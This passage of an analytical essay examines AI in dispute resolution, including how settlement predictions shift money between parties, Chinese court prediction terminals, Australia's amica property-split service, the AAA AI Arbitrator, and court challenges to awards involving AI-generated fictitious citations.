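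A disclosure rule would need a threshold, because ordinary legal search engines and word processors now contain AI. If the rule covered every use, almost every judgment would include a standard disclosure sentence, and parties would learn nothing from it. A duty to disclose only material contributions would be more informative, although judges would disagree about what is material. That duty should cover a summary of evidence that the judge did not read in full, but not corrections to punctuation.

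No statement can prove that a judge thought independently, and a judge can still hide her use of a private chatbot. But a false statement would be misconduct that a disciplinary body could punish if it found a record of the chatbot use. Under current English guidance, a judge who does not disclose her use of AI has generally broken no rule.

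## Settlement suggestions in mediation and AI-drafted arbitration awards

A judge who uses a chatbot without disclosing it must still give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal. A mediator who suggests a settlement figure gives no reasons. If the parties settle, their agreement seldom explains the figure, and courts rarely reopen the agreement. It is also unclear how many mediation tools the EU's AI Act covers. A party therefore has to assess a suggested figure herself before signing.

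In mediation, either party can override the software by refusing the settlement it suggests. Neither needs anyone's permission, so they are freer than a judge who must explain to a superior why she departed from a recommendation. But refusing usually means going to trial, which is expensive and risky. Whether a trial is worth the money depends on its likely result, which the software is meant to predict.

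### How a prediction moves money

Suppose a builder claims €10,000 from a café owner for a new kitchen, and the owner says the work was so bad that he owes nothing. A court would award the builder the full €10,000 or nothing. A trial would cost each side €1,500, whatever the result. The mediator's software estimates that the builder has a 60% chance of winning.

On average, a trial would earn the builder 0.6 × 10,000 − 1,500 = €4,500 and cost the owner 0.6 × 10,000 + 1,500 = €7,500. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both better off than a trial, and the midpoint, €6,000, saves each €1,500.

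In general, if the claim is V, the chance of winning is p and each side's costs are c, the range runs from pV − c to pV + c. Its width is always 2c, but its position depends on the prediction. A change of 15 points moves both ends by €1,500:

| Predicted chance of winning | Least the builder should accept | Most the owner should pay | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | €3,000 | €6,000 | €4,500 |
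| 60% | €4,500 | €7,500 | €6,000 |
| 75% | €6,000 | €9,000 | €7,500 |

If the correct prediction is 60% but the software shows both sides 45%, they may settle at €4,500. The builder then receives €1,500 less than she would have with an accurate prediction. She gains nothing by avoiding the trial, while the owner saves €3,000. If they settle at €4,000, still within the range the software implies, she is €500 worse off on average than if she had gone to court. A prediction of 75% would hurt the owner in the same way.

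Neither of them would notice the mistake. The builder settles for €4,500 and believes she has gained €1,500, because she thinks a trial was worth only €3,000 to her. The mediator records a success. Because the case never reaches a judge, nobody learns who would have won.

The same error does more damage where the loser pays both sides' costs. With an accurate prediction of 60%, the range would be €4,800 to €7,800. A prediction of 45% would move the midpoint to €4,350, €450 less than a trial is worth to the builder.

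The parties may also rely on different predictions. If the builder believes her chance of winning is 75% and the owner believes it is 45%, she will accept no less than €6,000 and he will pay no more than €6,000. If their estimates differ by more than 30 percentage points, they will go to trial, and each will spend €1,500 that a settlement would have saved.

These calculations assume that both sides care only about the average result. The builder has a 40% chance of losing €1,500 and recovering nothing. If that would put her out of business, she may sensibly accept €3,500. A wealthier opponent can exploit her need to avoid that risk, even when the prediction is perfect.

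### What a party needs to know about a prediction

The builder cannot assess the 60% without knowing which cases it came from. Suppose builders won 60 of the last 100 similar claims, but 50 of the 100 customers never responded and lost automatically. The 60% is correct for all 100 claims, but builders won only 10 of the 50 that customers contested. This owner is contesting the claim, so a better estimate is 20%, which puts the settlement range at €500 to €3,500.

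Both sides also need to know how large the error might be compared with their costs. If they settle at the midpoint of the predicted range and each pays their own costs, an error leaves one of them worse off than a trial only when it exceeds c/V. That limit is 15 points here, so they could tolerate an error of up to 10 points but not one of 25. For a €100,000 claim with costs of €5,000 a side, the limit is only 5 points, so software accurate enough for the kitchen dispute could be too inaccurate for a larger one.

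Counterfactual explanations, which show what would change a prediction, are more useful in mediation than after a judgment. They do little to help people contest a finished decision, but the builder can still act on what she learns. If a signed handover note would raise her chance from 45% to 60%, finding it is worth €1,500 to her at the midpoint.

An explanation, or even a change in the prediction, can also reveal what one side told the mediator in private, which mediators often promise not to repeat. Suppose the owner privately admits that he has no photographs of the faults, and the prediction on the shared screen then rises from 60% to 75%. The builder can guess that the owner has admitted something damaging. A shared prediction should therefore use only facts that both sides have seen.

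### Predictions in Chinese court lobbies

Article 11 of the Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2022 Opinions on judicial AI supports outcome prediction for people who have not yet gone to trial. It lists question-and-answer services about litigation and mediation, tools that help people assess what to expect from a lawsuit (诉讼预期辅助评估), and recommendation of judicial resources (司法资源推荐), which could include a suitable mediation service. The English translation gives the last item as "judicial resolution recommendation", which sounds like software that proposes settlement terms. The article doesn't mention such software, but its list is open-ended, so courts could still develop it.

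Many Chinese courts already had "one-stop terminals" in their lobbies. In their Judicature International interview, Chen and Li say these terminals show would-be plaintiffs their percentage chance of winning. The figure is reportedly based on the nature of the dispute and the judgments in similar cases. The terminals also set out how much money and time a lawsuit would take and how it would damage relationships, and some outline the relevant law.

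The plaintiff learns roughly where the percentage comes from, but the interview doesn't mention a margin of error or what would change the figure. The data are also incomplete, because courts do not publish every judgment and the share they publish varies by province. The interviewer, law professor Shitong Qiao, cites a study that predicted the results of Chinese administrative cases with about 80% accuracy, and he expects civil cases to be less certain. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to one person's chances, because if government bodies won 80% of administrative cases, a program that always predicted a government win would also be 80% accurate.

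The plaintiff can easily ignore the terminal's percentage and file her claim, and some terminals will draft the complaint. She is clearly a user under Article 5, so she may stop at any time. Article 6's duty to state a product's performance and limits also fits her situation better than a defendant's, because she is at the terminal. If she chooses to mediate online, China's separate online mediation rules, in force since January 2022, require the parties' consent.

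However, the court that provides the prediction has an interest in whether she settles. Chen says that the terminals try to steer people towards settlement, and that courts still assess judges partly by how many cases they mediate successfully. If a terminal told the builder in the kitchen dispute that her chance was 45% instead of 60%, she would accept €1,500 less, making a settlement more likely. Chen and Li do not allege that any court sets its predictions low, but a court would have little reason to look for an unintended error in that direction, because the error would help clear its docket.

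There is little evidence on how the terminals affect settlements. Chen and Li found it difficult to approach people using them, so they relied on interviews in local newspapers. One litigant said that he chose mediation after learning his chances and the likely costs, and that he was satisfied with his choice. His satisfaction is weak evidence that he settled well, because the builder who accepted €4,500 because of a false prediction would also be satisfied.

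### A suggested split for separating couples

Australia's amica, an online service that helps separating couples divide their property, suggests the settlement terms themselves. Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets* reports that the government spent A$3 million on the service, which suits couples who are fairly amicable and have simple affairs.

The couple first list what they own and owe, and agree on statements about what each contributed, including time off work to look after children. The software then suggests a percentage split. In an example screen on amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property*, the user would receive 45% (A$450,000) and their former partner 55% (A$550,000). The only explanation on the screen is that the suggestion reflects "how lawyers would handle a case like yours".

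In this example each percentage point is worth A$10,000, but the screen shows no range. If competent lawyers could argue for anything between 42% and 52%, a user who accepts 45% might give up as much as A$70,000 without knowing that the percentage was open to argument.

The explanation also leaves out part of what the suggestion draws on. According to Legal Futures, the software considers both the agreements that similar couples commonly reach and how courts handle such disputes, which can differ. If people who gave up work to raise children often accept 45% to avoid a fight when a court would give them 55%, software that learned from their agreements would present 45% to the next couple as fair.

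A user can accept the suggestion and send it to her former partner, or change the percentages and explain why. Both must agree before anything goes ahead, so either can reject the software's figure. But she can accept the figure with one click, whereas to change it she must justify her own figure to someone who can reply that a neutral program suggested a different one.

An agreement made through amica is not binding, according to South Australia's Law Handbook, but the service can also prepare an application for consent orders, which make the terms enforceable. Australian courts make these orders only if they consider the division just and equitable. This gives couples an independent check that many mediated settlements lack, but applying is optional.

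According to the Legal Services Commission of South Australia, a single-sided version called amica one gives one partner an estimated split without involving the other. It takes 15 to 30 minutes and requires only a postcode, and amica then encourages the user to invite the former partner to the full service. This could help someone whose partner has always handled the money. She could presumably also run it twice with one answer changed, to see how much three years of childcare add to her share. But if she doesn't know about her partner's second pension, the estimate will leave it out, and she will start negotiating from a misleading figure.

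amica's description of its property service gives no figures on how many couples accept the suggested split or change it. Asking each partner for a proposal first would let the service measure how far its suggestion moves them.

### Experiments on predictions and AI mediators

Research on negotiation suggests that a neutral prediction could help parties settle. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file on a Texas road accident claim and asked them to negotiate. When participants knew which side they would represent before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. Those who read the evidence as the plaintiff expected a higher award than those who read it as the defendant, and that difference can leave no settlement from which both sides expect to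 gain.

Having parties consider the weaknesses in their own case may be a better remedy than giving them a number. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked participants to list those weaknesses before negotiating, and the rate of failed negotiations fell from 35% to 4%. Mediation software could do something similar by showing the builder the best evidence against her, with or without a percentage. She could check that evidence, which she can't do with a 60% figure alone.

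Language models can also write what a mediator might say. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan and colleagues had models and people respond to 50 written disputes. Evaluators who did not know which messages came from models rated the models' messages as good as or better than the human ones in 84% of cases. Newer models would probably do better. But the disputes were scenarios, so the experiment did not test whether the messages would lead to more or fairer settlements.

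None of these experiments shows whether a figure presented as neutral anchors the weaker party more than the stronger one. One reason to expect this is that a builder with no lawyer has no other estimate. If the software wrongly estimates 45%, she may accept as little as €3,000. If a lawyer has told her 60% and she gives the two estimates equal weight, she will use 52.5% and hold out for at least €3,750, which halves the cost of the error. Researchers could test this by giving pairs the same dispute, randomly showing them a high or low prediction, and giving only some participants a lawyer's estimate.

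### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Arbitration is closer to a trial than mediation is, because its awards are binding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers arbitrations, launched its "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, calls it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and at first offered it only for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents. The AAA now also offers it for commercial disputes of the same kind. Both parties must agree to use it.

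In the process described on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises these, and the parties correct any mistakes. The software then produces a timeline and an account of each side's position and the key issues, and the parties can comment on these for the arbitrator. Next, it analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews both the analysis and the draft, makes any changes she thinks necessary, and issues the final award.

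The parties never see the analysis or the draft. A roofer can correct the software if it misreads the date on which he gave notice of extra work. But if it concludes from the correct date that the notice came too late, he learns this only if the conclusion appears in the final award. He has more opportunity to check the inputs than a defendant in most courts that use such tools, but he cannot challenge the software's reasoning before the arbitrator adopts it.

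Unlike a Shenzhen judge, the arbitrator reads a proposed result before she decides, so the sum in the draft may anchor her. The association's description includes no step in which she records her own view first. In a documents-only case she has no testimony or other unrecorded facts to add, so she can improve on the draft only by reading the same papers better than the software did.

The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and resolution times 20–25% shorter. Its information sheet of 8 October 2025 gave savings of "35%+" and the same reduction in time before the tool was launched (American Arbitration Association, 2025), so the figures did not originally come from decided cases. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) attributes them to early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly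 because both sides must consent. The association's page now refers to "early results" but does not say how many awards the tool has issued or how often arbitrators changed the draft.

Consent may stay hard to get once a dispute has begun. A roofer who is owed money wants a quick decision, but the customer who owes it may benefit from delay. Businesses that agree to the tool in their contracts will probably use it more.

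Cheaper proceedings would also narrow the settlement range. If each side's costs in the kitchen dispute fell by 35%, from €1,500 to €975, the range would run from €5,025 to €6,975. A prediction error of just under 10 points, instead of 15, would then eliminate one side's gain from settling at the midpoint. The parties would need a more accurate prediction, but they would lose less by refusing to settle.

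The association also offers a prediction tool, the Resolution Simulator. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) describes it as a way for one party to get a simulated, non-binding decision when preparing to settle. The simulation uses only that party's submission. A builder who enters her own evidence and guesses at the owner's may see 75%, while the owner, doing the same, sees 45%. If both believe their results, the simulator will have removed any gain from settling. A careful lawyer would run it again with the strongest version of the other side's case.

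### Challenges to awards

In an early American challenge, a claimant named LaPaglia, who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the petition alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role". The 29-page award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and allegedly included facts that were not in the record. The arbitrator had also mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the court dismissed the case in December 2025 without ruling on the allegations. It lacked jurisdiction, partly because the sum at stake was under $75,000.

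The Quebec Superior Court did decide the question in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). A company that houses adults in care claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the company had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. To support this, he cited an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award, none of which existed.

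In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled Jeanniot's arbitration award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Quebec courts cannot overturn an award for an error of law, but they can annul it if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. The court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision from that person, and noted that people often discover a first impression is wrong when they try to write reasons for it. An arbitrator may use research assistants and reliable AI tools, but may not hand over the decision or the responsibility for writing it. Every authority behind Jeanniot's own reasoning was fictitious, so the court concluded that he had probably delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

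Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review. He said he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, he used AI after writing his decision, as did the Colombian judge whose decision survived. As in the Johannesburg case, the fictitious citations alone do not establish how he used the tool. Judge Opperman made no finding on that question in Johannesburg, but the Quebec court inferred delegation on the balance of probabilities, without an expert witness.

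The dismissal may have been legally correct. The Quebec Superior Court cited a real appeal decision that upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. But it found that the false authorities had probably affected the result, because checking them might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. This is plausible, since another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same issue. The court added that an award might survive if AI played a minor part or the false references concerned a less important point. Such a challenge would probably be harder under English law, where, Mayer Brown explains, the losing party must show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity.

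Parties who choose the AAA's tool agree to let software draft the award, so they could not easily object to that alone. They also agree that a human will review the draft, so an arbitrator who signed it unread would break the agreement. The parties would struggle to prove this because they see only the final text. Keeping the software's draft under seal, as courts could do with judges' prompts, would preserve the evidence.
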